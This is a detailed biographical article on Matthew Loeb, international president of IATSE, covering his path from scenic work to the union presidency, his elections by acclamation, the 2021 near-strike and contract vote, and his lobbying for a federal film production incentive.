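# Matthew Loeb: From Scenic Work to the Presidency of IATSE

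## From New York film sets to the union's national staff, 1988–2008

Matthew D. Loeb is an American labor leader who has been international president of the International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE) since 31 July 2008. The union represents crews in film, television, theater, concerts and trade shows in the United States and Canada, including camera operators, grips, costumers, editors, scenic painters and stage carpenters. It had nearly 170,000 members in 2025, according to TheWrap's *Matthew Loeb Secures Another Term as IATSE International President at Union Convention*. Before becoming president, Loeb worked on film sets in New York and then spent fourteen years on the union's national staff.

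### The union and its locals

People usually belong to IATSE through a local, a branch with its own officers that covers a craft, an area or both. Under IATSE's *Constitution and Bylaws* (2026), fifteen or more qualified workers can apply for a charter, which sets the work the new local covers. New York City has one local for stagehands, another for wardrobe workers and another for film studio mechanics. Each local runs its own affairs as long as its rules don't conflict with the union's constitution. The International, the central body above the locals, grants charters, hears appeals and holds contracts that cover many locals at once.

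The union's highest authority is its convention, a meeting of delegates from the locals now held every four years. A local gets one delegate for its charter and roughly one more for every hundred members, so a local of 500 can send six. The delegates elect the president, the general secretary-treasurer and thirteen vice presidents. These fifteen officers make up the General Executive Board, which meets at least twice a year and governs between conventions.

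The president has a good deal of power of his own. He appoints the national staff, subject to the board's approval, and interprets the constitution, subject to appeal. He can also call a meeting of any local and chair it himself. If the presidency falls vacant mid-term, the board elects a successor by secret ballot from its own members, which is how Loeb first got the job.

### Scenic artist or stagehand?

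Loeb seems to have worked in the scenic trade, according to accounts of his early working life. People sometimes describe him as a former stagehand, perhaps because the name of the union he led includes "stage employees."

The most detailed of these accounts is a June 2011 Los Angeles Times profile, *Matt Loeb of IATSE takes a more aggressive role*, which drew on one of his first interviews as president. Loeb grew up in Cleveland and started in the entertainment business in New York in 1988, tidying sets and looking after timecards in a job at a painters' union local. He was soon in effect the shop steward, who takes up coworkers' complaints and checks that the employer follows the contract. TheWrap calls him a former scenic artist whose films included *Jacob's Ladder* (1990) and *Malcolm X* (1992).

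Neither outlet mentions any work as a stagehand, and neither does Loeb's official IATSE biography, *Matthew D. Loeb*. The biography lists his membership in three locals, none of which is a stagehands' local. The closest is Local 52, the New York studio mechanics, whose members do much of the same work for film that stagehands do for theater. But Loeb joined Local 52 in 1996, two years after he went to work for the International, so his membership is weak evidence that he ever did that kind of work.

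Stagehands and scenic artists work in separate trades, and a career in one does not necessarily qualify a person for the other. Stagehands install, move and operate scenery and equipment. IATSE's charter for stage employees covers stage carpenters, property persons, stage electricians and other stage workers. Scenic artists' work includes painting backdrops, murals, portraits and skies. The union treats ordinary set painting as separate work, under another charter.

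The two press accounts differ slightly: the Los Angeles Times describes Loeb sweeping up and keeping timecards in his first job, while TheWrap calls him a former scenic artist. He may simply have moved from one job to the other. The scenic artists' union, United Scenic Artists Local 829, has long had more than one kind of member. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* separates designers and scenic artists from "industrial" members, who pay lower dues, and describes how an industrial member can add the scenic artist category. Those are today's rules, and Loeb's biographers don't record which class he entered in 1989 or whether he took the local's scenic artist exam. "Former scenic artist" is probably right, but it rests on TheWrap's description.

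The stagehand label may have come from confusing Loeb with two colleagues. Thomas Short, his predecessor as president, and Michael Miller, who took over Loeb's film and television post in 2008, were both stagehands from Cleveland's Local 27. Loeb also has a connection to Cleveland, but not through stagehand work or Local 27.

### Why 1989 is the wrong date

Loeb's trade also affects when he became an IATSE member. He joined Local 829 in 1989, when it belonged to the International Brotherhood of Painters and Allied Trades. The local is part of IATSE today, but joining it in 1989 did not make him an IATSE member.

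The scenic artists had changed affiliation more than once. They organized in 1897 and were briefly an IATSE local, according to United Scenic Artists Local 829's *History*. The national labor federation then ruled that they belonged with the painters. They chose to remain independent until June 1918, when they accepted a charter as an autonomous local of the painters' brotherhood. Relations with IATSE were often bad after that. NYU Libraries' *United Scenic Artists Records*, a guide to the local's archive, describes intense disputes between the two in the 1940s, including a 1948–49 Hollywood strike after which IATSE took over several categories of scenic artists in California.

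By the 1990s, Local 829 wanted to leave its parent, the painters' union. The trade magazine Live Design covered the break almost day by day. On 7 April 1999 the local mailed its members a ballot on secession without telling the parent union. A week later the painters' president, Michael Monroe, came to the New York office with seven others and announced a trusteeship, which would put the local under the parent's control. The argument got so heated that the police came. Monroe's side said that members had heard only one side of the case and stood to lose benefits. But a federal judge, Richard Owen, threw out the trusteeship the next day, and on 23 April he ruled that the vote was a democratic process.

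The count on 27 April was 1,929 for leaving and 23 against. IATSE's General Executive Board then approved the local's return unanimously.

Loeb's Local 829 membership became an IATSE membership only in 1999, when he had already been on IATSE's staff for five years. Neither Live Design nor the local's history links him to the vote, and IATSE credits Short.

The earliest IATSE local in Loeb's official biography is Local 491, which represents film and television technicians in the Carolinas and the area around Savannah, Georgia. He was a charter member in 1994. The union doesn't give the month of the charter, so it is unclear whether he joined the local before or after he joined the union's staff that June. The union's current constitution requires anyone the president appoints to be a member in good standing. If the same rule applied in 1994, Loeb needed some form of IATSE membership by June,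 though not necessarily through a local, since the constitution also allows people to belong to the union directly.

### Representative, director, vice president

Loeb's first national post was International Representative, in June 1994. Representatives are the International's field staff, who organize workers, negotiate contracts and help locals in trouble. IATSE allows a Representative to stand in for the president wherever the president could act. The Representative answers only to the president, who can end the appointment at any time. This made the job powerful for somebody with no elected office, but also precarious, particularly when the presidency changed hands. Alfred Di Tolla, who was president when Loeb joined the staff, resigned that year, and Short took over in December.

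Loeb stayed for Short's entire tenure, so he evidently got on well enough with the new president. He also chaired the East Coast Council. In July 2008 the union said he had done so for "better than 14 years", so he must have started by about the time he became a Representative. The council's role is much less clear, because the union lists the chairmanship among his posts without explaining it and the Los Angeles Times mentions it only in passing.

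In 1998 Short's administration reorganized the International into five divisions: stagecraft, film and television production, organizing, trade shows, and Canadian affairs. Loeb became the first director of the film and television division. The union doesn't give a date for his appointment, but it came with the restructuring, so it was probably in 1998 or shortly after. When Miller succeeded him in 2008, IATSE described the role as overseeing all of the International's film and television production operations in the United States and Canada and reporting directly to the president. Loeb also created the post of assistant director at that point, which suggests that he had found the job too big for one person.

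In February 2002 the General Executive Board, which fills its own vacancies between conventions, elected him an international vice president. Delegates to the union's 65th convention confirmed him in 2005. He kept the film and television post while serving as vice president. Unlike a staff job, the vice presidency gave him a vote on the board and made him eligible for the presidency if it came open mid-term.

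In the early 1990s, Loeb took courses at the National Labor College in Maryland, a school for union members and officials, as he recalled in a speech reported in IATSE's *National Labor College Honors President Loeb*. In February 2008 he completed a Bachelor of Science degree with a concentration in labor studies at Empire State College, part of the State University of New York. He was in his forties and had been a vice president for six years. He became president five months later, so the degree can't explain much of his rise. The earlier courses might, since he took them around the time he moved from film sets into full-time union work.

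### Term agreements, and who gets the credit

The achievement IATSE cites most often from Loeb's years on staff is the spread of term agreements. A term agreement is a contract between the union and a producer that covers the productions the company makes during a set period, whereas a single-production contract ends when the film does.

The difference matters because a production company hires a crew, shoots for some weeks and lets everyone go. If the union has a contract for only that film, it has to start again with the next, often with a different crew in a different state. A company with a term agreement has accepted union terms before it hires anybody. Employer contributions to the crew's health and pension plans can also continue from one job to the next, which is hard to arrange when every second job is nonunion.

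This was most useful outside Hollywood. In Los Angeles, the union already had a standing contract with the major studios, the Hollywood Basic Agreement. A technician in North Carolina was in a weaker position because he or she depended on companies that came for a shoot and then left. In *Who We Are*, IATSE Local 491 still links national signatures to local work, telling producers that if their company has signed with the unions, the local will negotiate a contract for technicians in its area. Commercials offered similar opportunities, and IATSE reached its first agreement with the association of independent commercial producers in November 1996.

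Two announcements the union issued on 31 July 2008 bear on how much of this was Loeb's doing, and they give different numbers. In announcing his election, IATSE (2008) credited Loeb with an organizing and bargaining strategy that "laid the foundation" for more than 1,000 term agreements in film, television, music videos and commercials. The other announcement, *IA President Thomas C. Short Announces Retirement*, was a tribute to the outgoing president. According to the tribute, when Short took office in late 1994 the International had just two term agreements, the Hollywood Basic Agreement and a contract with the Broadway producers' league, and the total had since grown to nearly 2,000.

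The two numbers are compatible because Loeb's covers film, television and related work, while Short's covers the whole union, including live theater and trade shows. Film agreements could easily account for half or more of the larger total. But the union published no list or breakdown with either figure, so it is impossible to check whether it counted the same way both times or whether the 1,000 includes expired agreements.

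The union has also changed how it assigns credit. In its 2008 announcement, IATSE placed Loeb's strategy "under the leadership of President Emeritus Short" and cited "thousands" of new members. In the official biography now on its website, the union omits Short and cites "tens of thousands", with many of them getting health and retirement benefits for the first time.

Outside evidence gives the membership claim a little support. The Department for Professional Employees, AFL-CIO's *International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees* puts membership at 74,344 in 1993, and Loeb gave a figure of more than 111,000 on the day he became president. The union therefore grew by about 49 percent, or some 37,000 people, so "tens of thousands" is a reasonable description of its overall growth. It is less certain that one strategy in one division brought in that many. About 3,100 of the new members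 arrived together when Local 829 changed unions, and others will have come from theaters and trade shows. The department is also part of the labor federation to which IATSE belongs, and its figure may well have come from IATSE.

There is no outside count of the agreements to compare with the union's. The Los Angeles Times confirms that Loeb ran the film and television division and reports that Short was credited with increasing the union's ranks and unifying its quarrelsome locals, but it gives no figures for contracts. If the division of labor worked as the union describes it, I think Short built the structure and had the final say, and Loeb ran the film campaign within it. The 2008 wording, which mentions both men, fits that reading better than the current biography does.

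## Election in 2008, five re-elections and posts in union federations

Loeb became president because Thomas Short left a year before his term ended. The General Executive Board met at a San Diego hotel on 28 July 2008 for its regular summer session. Loeb, who attended as fifth vice president, still ran the film and television division. On Thursday, 31 July, Short gave his resignation letter to the general secretary-treasurer, James Wood.

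According to the minutes in IATSE's *Official Bulletin* (2008), Short told the board that neither his health nor union politics had prompted the decision. He said that after 40 years in the union, he wanted to do other things. A long round of tributes followed, with gifts that included a crystal lion and a golf trip to Pebble Beach. The union lawyer Dale Short praised his brother for not staying in office too long, as he suggested some earlier presidents had.

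The board then met in closed session and voted unanimously for Loeb. Short swore him in. The board also elected Craig Carlson, of Chicago's stage local, to the vice presidency Loeb had just given up.

The minutes record the result but not the discussion, so it is unclear whether anyone else wanted the job. Four vice presidents ranked above Loeb, but Playbill, the theater magazine, reported that he was already rumored to be the likely successor. The unanimous vote on the day of the resignation also suggests that the board had largely settled the matter beforehand.

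### Why the board chose

Neither ordinary members nor their locals had a vote on Short's successor, because IATSE's constitution has the board fill a mid-term vacancy. The new president serves only the rest of the term, and a vice president's rank doesn't affect the choice. The clause is the same in the 2013 and current editions, so it very probably applied in 2008 too.

The alternative was a special convention. Calling one requires either a unanimous board vote or a referendum of the locals, which a third of them can demand. With a regular convention due in 2009, there was little reason to call one. Because the board had chosen him, Loeb entered his first convention election as the sitting president.

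### Five conventions, five full terms

Delegates have re-elected Loeb at every convention since then.

| Year | Place | Delegates |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Orlando, Florida | 836 |
| 2013 | Boston | More than 800 |
| 2017 | Hollywood, Florida | More than 870 |
| 2021 | Online | No figure in the union's announcement |
| 2025 | Honolulu | 982 |

Loeb won the last four elections by acclamation, without a ballot, because nobody else was nominated. In 2013 he led a slate known as "Matt's Team", and IATSE announced that all of its candidates had run unopposed. The same thing happened in 2017, when Ed Brown of Local 44 nominated him and Ray Brown of Local 479 seconded, according to IATSE. Loeb's official biography confirms that he won in Orlando in 2009 but doesn't mention whether he had an opponent.

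IATSE reported that the 982 delegates in Honolulu were the most in its history. The union counted delegates from "nearly 400" locals in 2013 and from 261 in 2017, but these figures may not be comparable. The first may be the number of locals in the whole union, since Loeb gave almost the same number for that in 2013. If so, perhaps a third of the locals sent no delegates in 2017.

Loeb began his fifth full term in 2025, after those that began in 2009, 2013, 2017 and 2021. It was his sixth term if one includes the year he served out for Short. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the major studios, congratulated him on a "fourth term" (AMPTP, 2025). The mistake may come from Loeb's IATSE biography, which omits the 2017 election and calls the 2021 one the start of his "third full term".

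Each term has lasted four years because delegates at the union's 64th convention, before Loeb became president, lengthened the gap between conventions from three years to four, according to IATSE. TheWrap noted in 2025 that there is no term limit. Loeb passed Short's time in office in 2022 and will have been president for 21 years if he completes the current term.

### How much support does acclamation show?

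After the Boston convention, the trade publication Below the Line asked Loeb what it meant that none of the 19 candidates for national office had faced an opponent. "It says the members and the locals trust the International," he replied, adding that the delegates were engaged and happy with the leadership, not complacent. In 2021 IATSE made the same argument more strongly, writing that the lack of opposing nominations "indicates overwhelming support".

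I think this argument has some merit. A rival needs only one nominator and one seconder from among 800 or more delegates, and any vote that follows is secret. If a large group of delegates had wanted Loeb out, somebody would probably have run against him at one of those four conventions.

But that is evidence about delegates, since members don't vote directly for president. They elect delegates from their local or, if the local's rules allow it, local officers who become delegates automatically. A member might vote for an officer for handling grievances well and have no particular view of Loeb. Members could also be unhappy without anyone challenging him. They were sharply divided over a contract within months of his 2021 acclamation.

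Some of the election rules also make a challenge difficult. Under IATSE's current constitution, only delegates and sitting national officers can run for president, so an outsider must first win a place in a local's delegation. Nominations can stay open until noon on the Thursday of convention week, with voting by Friday morning, so a challenger who emerged at the convention could have less than a day to campaign. The president appoints the officials who run the election, subject to the board's approval. The board also rules on disputes over delegates' credentials, though the convention can overturn its decisions.

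The most plausible challengers are probably the vice presidents, who know the union and already have a national profile. Some of them also work for the International. In 2008, five of the thirteen were running its departments or its West Coast office, and Loeb appointed one of them, Michael Miller, to head film and television. A vice presidency alone pays $24,473 in 2026, which is too little to live on, compared with $593,116 for the president. Running against the president could put a vice president's main job at risk. This is a reason not to treat the absence of a rival as proof of enthusiasm for Loeb, though it doesn't mean he has ever threatened anybody.

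The acclamations are decent evidence that Loeb has faced no organized opposition among delegates, but they only weakly indicate how the membership would vote if it could.

### The 120-day rule

Critics of the union's elections have also objected to a work requirement for candidates for local office. The requirement does not apply to the presidency, for which a candidate needs five years as an active working member in good standing. But local officers often serve as convention delegates, so the requirement also affects who chooses the president.

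In Orlando in 2009, delegates adopted the requirement that a member must have worked at least 120 days in the previous 36 months within a local's jurisdiction to hold office there. IATSE explained in its *Official Bulletin* (2009) that it wanted to stop people with no attachment to the industry from controlling the union. Time served as a local officer counted toward the 120 days. The president could waive the rule, a power the union intended mainly for locals where work is scarce.

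The best-known challenge came from Haskell Wexler, a cinematographer with two Academy Awards and a longtime critic of IATSE. In 2010 he tried to run for the national board of Local 600, the cinematographers' guild. The guild and the International ruled him and another candidate, Chuck Ozeas, ineligible. Wexler was still working in his late eighties, but mostly on documentaries made without IATSE contracts.

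Wexler complained to the U.S. Department of Labor and won a partial victory, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Guild to hold new board election after Labor Dept. says Wexler was unfairly disqualified* (2011). The department found the rule reasonable but objected to how the union had applied it to Wexler and Ozeas, who hadn't had enough notice to comply. Less than ten months had passed between the Orlando convention and the guild's election in May 2010. The guild's board agreed to rerun the election with both men as candidates, at a cost of about $25,000. Wexler had already turned down an appointment as an alternate board member, calling the offer "insulting".

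Other members of Local 600 challenged the rule more directly. They argued that it favored incumbents, because time in office counted as work, and that the local should count any work in its territory, not only jobs under its contracts. The U.S. Department of Labor (2011) rejected both arguments in two letters in June 2011. It reasoned that officers need to know members' jobs and working conditions, and that serving the union is a good reason for not working in the craft.

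One complainant also argued that the rule would shut out women, minorities and older members, who, the complainant said, got less union work. The department replied that the rule treated everyone the same on its face and that discrimination by the industry was outside the scope of its investigation. It therefore never tested whether the rule had that effect, though this seems to me the most serious of the objections.

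In his 2013 interview, Loeb defended the rule as "pretty liberal" because a member could work 120 days in one year, not work for the next two and a half years, and still qualify. Delegates had just voted to keep the rule, which Loeb saw as democracy in action. He estimated that only a dozen or so had wanted to change it, though nobody took an exact count.

His arithmetic is right, and an average of 40 days a year isn't much for someone with regular union jobs. But that doesn't really answer Wexler, who said he had been working continuously, because most of his work didn't count. The delegates' vote wasn't a fully neutral test either, since any local officers among them had already met the requirement or received a waiver.

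The rule still stands, though the current constitution is somewhat more generous than the 2009 version. It credits time as an employee of a local or of the International, as well as time as a local officer. This helps union staff who want to run for local office, but not members in Wexler's position.

### The AFL-CIO Executive Council

Loeb gained his first post outside IATSE within a week of his election. On 5 August 2008, the Executive Council of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, met in Chicago and approved him for the seat Short had left vacant. The union's magazine dates the approval to 6 August, but IATSE's announcement, dated 6 August, places the vote on Tuesday, which was the 5th.

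The council consists of the federation's two top officers and 55 vice presidents, who guide its work, according to the postal workers' union, APWU (2026). Loeb is therefore one of 57 members. The New Jersey State AFL-CIO, whose own president joined the council in 2017, said then that it was made up mostly of international union presidents, like Loeb. The seat gives him a say in the federation's national priorities, but it probably reflects IATSE's standing as much as his own. In 2013 he described the federation's "big push" as changing how people see organized labor.

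According to his official biography, AFL-CIO conventions re-elected Loeb in 2009, 2013, 2017 and 2021. The last date is almost certainly wrong. Michigan Public's *Organizing and adding members are top goals for the newly elected AFL-CIO president* (2022) reported on a convention in Philadelphia in June 2022, where Liz Shuler won a four-year term as president. An AFL-CIO release republished in the Maritime Trades Department's *Shuler, Redmond Reelected at AFL-CIO* (2026) also dates her first full term to 2022. The 2017 convention was the 28th and the 2026 convention the 30th, so there was only one in between. If Loeb won another term after 2017, he must have done so in 2022.

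It is unconfirmed whether Loeb kept the seat in June 2026. AFGE, the government employees' union, wrote in *AFL-CIO Reelects Key Leaders as Unions Organize 1 Million Workers* that two of its leaders were "among the 55 vice presidents who were reelected" in Minneapolis. Read literally, that would include Loeb if he was still on the council. He was also still president of IATSE, so losing the seat would be surprising, but this is an inference rather than a record of his election.

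### International posts

Loeb also sits on the World Executive Board of UNI Global Union, an international federation of service-industry unions. He is president of its media and entertainment sector, which brings together unions of film, broadcasting and live-performance workers. The sector re-elected him unanimously in 2023. His biography gives no date for his first election to the post.

On 9 December 2010 he became a vice president of PANARTES, the sector's branch for the Americas. This is his earliest UNI post with a known date.

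These positions give him regular contact with unions whose members often work for the same studios and streaming companies as IATSE's, but no control over those unions' contracts. Loeb is president of the media sector but probably doesn't run it day to day, because it has a separate head, Johannes Studinger, who was a guest at IATSE's 2009 convention and spoke at the one in 2025.

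## Strikes, organizing and lobbying during his presidency

Under Thomas Short, IATSE mostly avoided public fights with employers. Short prioritized labor peace and sometimes criticized other Hollywood unions for their militancy. Loeb changed course a little over two years into his presidency, with a strike at a weight-loss show.

### "The Biggest Loser"

In November 2010 the crew of "The Biggest Loser," an NBC weight-loss competition, walked off the set, a ranch in Calabasas, California, and filming stopped the next day. Performers and directors had union agreements with the production, but the crew did not. The producers had refused to recognize the union and the walkout surprised them, according to an unnamed source in the Los Angeles Times' *'Biggest Loser' crew members go on strike*.

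Health insurance was the most concrete thing at stake. Crew members qualify for it by working enough hours on union jobs. In 2013 Loeb said the requirement was 400 hours in six months, or about seven 60-hour weeks. Hours on a nonunion show don't count, so someone could work steadily on a hit series and still have no union coverage.

Loeb publicly backed the strike. IATSE announced that 100 percent of the crew had voted to support the union, but it wouldn't tell reporters how many people that was. After two weeks, about 50 crew members won the right to count their hours toward health insurance. Loeb told the Los Angeles Times he had wanted to show that reality television "wasn't going to be ignored by us" and that the union "would pull the trigger."

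Fifty people is a tiny share of the union's membership, so the strike may have mattered more as a warning. By 2013 Loeb was naming Reveille, one of the three companies behind the show, among the big reality producers signing term agreements with the union. Other organizing took place in between, so those agreements can't be credited to the strike alone.

### How different was Loeb from Short?

In 2011 more than 80 IATSE members jeered U2 outside a theater in Winnipeg because the band had hired a nonunion crew to film a documentary. Loeb called the hiring "nothing short of union-busting."

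Loeb also changed how the union dealt with its own members. Short had clashed with dissidents, who disliked what the Los Angeles Times called his "mercurial management style." Loeb said he wanted to be approachable and to hear disagreement. Before the 2012 contract talks, the union held town meetings and hired a research firm to survey members about their health and pension plans. Steven Poster, who led the cinematographers' guild, said it was "new" for a president to want to hear directly from members.

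Loeb told Below the Line that there were six meetings, in New York and Los Angeles, and that he took questions himself. Members told him not to cut benefits, and he promised not to raise the number of hours they needed for coverage. The 2012 contract did not cut benefits or raise the hours requirement. When the interviewers asked about people who couldn't find seven weeks of work in half a year, he replied that the health plan was "not a charity, it's a business."

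Loeb also made peace with the Teamsters, who represent location managers and casting directors and had a long history of turf disputes with IATSE. In 2010 he approached their president, Jim Hoffa, and the two signed a mutual assistance pact. The Los Angeles Times didn't report the pact's terms.

Loeb was readier than Short to fight in public, but he doesn't seem to have seen employers in a fundamentally different way. In the same 2011 interview, he stressed what the union had in common with employers, including a campaign against piracy for which IATSE kept a full-time lobbyist in Washington. He said that he and the studios' chief executives shared the job of keeping the industry healthy.

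Loeb founded the union's education and training department and the IATSE Training Trust Fund. In 2013 he said that the union had had no training program two years earlier. Some locals already ran good programs, so the International's were mainly for locals that had none. The union also began paying for leadership courses for local officers. Loeb saw training as a form of organizing, because a better-trained crew is easier to sell to a producer who could hire nonunion workers.

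### Visual effects

Organizing visual-effects workers has taken much longer. Union contracts had traditionally covered makeup artists and others who made effects by hand, but by 2011 most computer graphics artists were freelancers without union protection or health benefits. Loeb found it "astounding" that theirs was the only trade on a movie without representation, and the union assigned a full-time organizer to them. The Animation Guild, an IATSE local, also had an organizer for them, Steve Kaplan, who had spent years working in visual effects. *Steve Kaplan, union official* (Curtin and Sanson, 2017) is an interview with him about why these workers were so hard to organize.

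Employers objected to the cost of union contracts. Dan Schmit owned Engine Room, a Los Angeles effects house with ten employees, most of whom already had health benefits. He sympathized with efforts to unionize the major studios but said a contract would hurt small firms like his, which relied on independent contractors and needed flexibility when bidding for work. Many California companies were also struggling to compete with foreign rivals that had cheaper labor and generous tax incentives. If union terms raised their costs, more work could move abroad.

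Loeb replied in 2013 that workers always hear that their jobs will disappear if they form a union. He said that effects artists had a legal right to representation and that employers were helping the union recruit them by treating them badly. But he said the artists would have to get past their fear and stand up for themselves.

Loeb addressed rights better than costs. He had no specific reply to Schmit's point about bidding, and he conceded that effects work is mobile. A studio can send computer files to Vancouver in minutes, but it can't easily move a Los Angeles stage crew there.

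The breakthrough came in September 2023, when visual-effects workers at Marvel Studios voted unanimously to join IATSE. Workers at Walt Disney Pictures followed in October. Both groups worked directly for a studio rather than an outside effects house, so their votes didn't test whether a firm like Schmit's could afford a union contract.

### The strike that didn't happen

In 2021 Loeb came close to calling the first nationwide strike in IATSE's history. Two contracts with the AMPTP, the studios' bargaining association, had expired together for the first time. The Basic Agreement covered more than 40,000 members in 13 West Coast locals, and the Area Standards Agreement covered more than 20,000 in 23 locals elsewhere. A joint walkout could have stopped much of American film and television production.

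Talks began in May and broke off in September. Loeb (2021), in *IATSE Int'l President Matthew Loeb Statement on Negotiations*, told members that the union was demanding reasonable rest, fair pay on streaming productions and a livable wage floor. In early October he asked them for the power to call a strike.

A local could strike only if 75 percent of its voters agreed. According to IATSE, no local fell below 96 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood crews give near unanimous support for strike authorization* (2021) reported 90 percent turnout and 52,706 yes votes, almost 99 percent of votes cast. The studios resumed negotiations. The union then set a strike date of 18 October, and the two sides settled the Basic Agreement on the 16th. TheWrap's *IATSE Reaches Tentative Deal With Producers to Avert Strike* quoted Loeb calling it "a Hollywood ending."

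The main terms were:

- at least 10 hours off between workdays
- weekends of 54 hours after a five-day week, or 32 hours after a six-day week
- higher penalties for employers who denied meal breaks
- annual raises of 3 percent, with larger increases for the lowest-paid workers
- better pay and conditions on streaming productions

The strike vote probably gave Loeb leverage, since the employers returned to bargaining only after it. IATSE also credited a letter to the AMPTP from 120 Democratic members of Congress, but they sent it just before the vote, so its separate effect is unclear.

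### Did the Basic Agreement lose the popular vote?

Members voted on both contracts from 12 to 14 November. The union's results show that the Basic Agreement passed narrowly, and only because of the way IATSE counts votes.

Each local has a number of delegate votes based on its size, and whichever side wins the vote among its members takes all of them. In Local 44, for example, 2,479 members voted for the Basic Agreement and 2,079 against, according to its business agent, Tobey Bays. All of Local 44's delegate votes therefore went to the yes side.

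These were the totals IATSE announced:

| Contract | Members, yes–no | Locals, yes–no | Delegate votes, yes–no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Agreement | 49.6%–50.4% | 8–5 | 256–188 |
| Area Standards Agreement | 52%–48% | 14–9 | 103–94 |
| Both combined | 50.3%–49.7% | 22–14 | 359–282 |

Turnout across the two contracts was 72 percent. If turnout was similar for the Basic Agreement alone, about 30,000 people voted on that contract, and it lost the popular vote by roughly 250 votes.

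IATSE emphasized the combined figure, which had a majority in favor. Below the Line compared this to adding up the votes on two similar ballot propositions and announcing majority support. The criticism is fair because the contracts were separate and covered different groups of members.

The delegate system doesn't always help the yes side. Its flaw is that a handful of people in one local can outweigh a majority of everyone voting. The Area Standards Agreement seems to have passed by just four votes in New Mexico's Local 480 (Maddaus, 2021, *IATSE's Area Standards Agreement Won by Four Votes in New Mexico*). If three yes voters there had switched sides, the contract would almost certainly have failed despite the support of 52 percent of members.

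### The case against the deal, and Loeb's reply

Critics complained mainly about hours, since a guarantee of 10 hours off still allows a 14-hour workday. The Los Angeles Times' *Film crew workers remain divided over new contract as voting begins* (2021) reported that opponents also thought the meal break protections were too weak. A popular demand was "12 hours on, 12 hours off," according to Labor Notes' *IATSE Members Launch Reform Caucus as Hollywood Strikes Wrap*. Critics also wanted raises that would address inflation.

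Streaming was the other big issue. Residuals, the payments for reusing a film or show, go into crew members' health and pension funds rather than to individual members. OnLabor's *The Aftereffects of IATSE's Strike Authorization* explained that the funds receive more when a show moves to another market or format, but only a one-time payment when a streaming service keeps a show on its own platform. Opponents wanted streaming companies to put more into the funds.

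On 21 October, the cinematographer Halyna Hutchins died in an accidental shooting on a New Mexico film set. Her death hardened opposition to the settlement among crews who already thought their working conditions were unsafe, although it was unrelated to the settlement's terms.

Loeb and the leaders of all 13 Hollywood locals defended the deal in a joint statement as "the best agreement possible after these many months of negotiations," according to the World Socialist Web Site (2021), a far-left outlet hostile to the union's leadership. After the vote, Loeb wrote in IATSE's *Official Bulletin* (2021) that the employers had "caved" in the face of the strike vote and that steep financial penalties would discourage abuses. "If the employers understand anything it's money," he added. He promised to monitor how the contract worked and to build on it in the next round.

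That is a reasonable defense of the penalties, but it leaves the complaint about 14-hour days unanswered, since an employer could schedule them without violating the new rest period. Loeb called the vote "close" and urged members to respect each other's choices, but he didn't mention that most of those voting on the Basic Agreement had rejected it.

Some of the anger was directed at Loeb himself. Many in Los Angeles thought that Loeb, who was based in New York, hadn't grasped how badly members wanted shorter days. Amy Duddleston, a board member of the editors' guild, called him "out of touch with the membership" and said she had never seen him at a union town hall, as Maddaus (2021) reported in a second article. Her remark seems to conflict with the town meetings of 2011 and 2012, which had done a lot for his reputation as a listener. She may have missed those meetings, or he may have stopped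 holding them.

In 2022 some dissatisfied members formed the Caucus of Rank-and-File Entertainment Workers (CREW). CREW brought 11 proposals to the 2025 convention, including direct election of the president and an end to the delegate system for contract votes, according to Labor Notes' *In Uncertain Times for Entertainment, IATSE Reformers See a Way Forward* (2025). Delegates still elect the president.

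Catoline reports in *IATSE Convention Commits to the Fight to Bring Jobs Home* that the convention gave members under the Area Standards Agreement a right in the union's constitution to vote on their own contract. They had already voted on it in 2021, so the amendment probably guaranteed an existing practice.

### A federal incentive for film production

In 2013 Loeb wouldn't take sides on the tax incentives that states use to attract film shoots. IATSE had members in the states that gained work and in those that lost it, and he left the lobbying to the locals. A federal incentive is easier for him to support because it is meant to bring work to the United States from abroad. It could still divide the union, since IATSE also represents crews in Canada, which has drawn American productions with subsidies.

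The 2025 convention unanimously backed a campaign for a federal incentive. The cinematographers' and editors' locals proposed the resolution, and Loeb took up the cause. He warned delegates that the campaign would be difficult under President Donald Trump, whom he described as openly hostile to unions. "We have to deal with the people who have the power," he said.

In February 2026 Loeb went to Washington to meet members of Congress and administration officials. He also appeared at an event promoting the incentive with the actor Jon Voight, Trump's special ambassador to Hollywood, and the heads of the Teamsters and the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major studios. The World Socialist Web Site's *SAG-AFTRA bureaucracy backs Trump's protectionist Hollywood agenda* (2026) described the trip as part of an alliance between union leaders, Trump and the studios.

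In 2025, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on foreign-made films. He later urged Congress to approve a production incentive instead, and IATSE welcomed his support on 1 September 2026, according to MyNewsLA.com's *IATSE Backs Trump's Push for Federal Film Production Incentive* (2026). The union said it had been the first American labor organization to call for such an incentive and was working with Voight and lawmakers from both parties.

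On 24 September a bipartisan group introduced the Motion Picture, Television, and Entertainment Revitalization Act, or MPTERA (H.R. 10582 in the House, S. 5552 in the Senate). Its Senate sponsors included the Republican Tim Scott and the Democrat Adam Schiff (Winslow, 2026, *MPA, Unions Back 'Motion Picture, Television, and Entertainment Revitalization Act'*).

The bill would give production companies a tax credit worth 20 percent of eligible pay for work in the United States, on top of any state incentives. The rate could rise to 30 percent for productions that meet conditions such as shooting in rural areas or bringing work back from overseas. To qualify, a project would have to cost more than $1 million and do at least 75 percent of its main filming in the country, according to *Film Tax Credit Bill Gets a Lame Duck Push From Trump* (Henderson, 2026). Visual-effects work would also count,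 so the bill would partly address the foreign competition that effects companies complained about in 2011.

In November, Loeb and Michael Miller, the union's film and television director, spent two days urging members of Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year. In a statement carried in the Labor Heritage Foundation's *IATSE Leaders Urge Congress to Pass Film and Television Jobs Bill* (2026), Loeb called it "the most significant jobs bill in entertainment history" and said it would create "hundreds of thousands" of jobs.

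Loeb's number looks high. A study commissioned by the MPA, which has reason to favor the credit, projected an average of 143,500 full-time-equivalent jobs a year through 2035, according to MyNewsLA.com's *Federal Film Tax Credit Could Add $125B in Production Spending, Study Says* (2026). Loeb's figure works only if he added up jobs across several years, which would count the same continuing job more than once.

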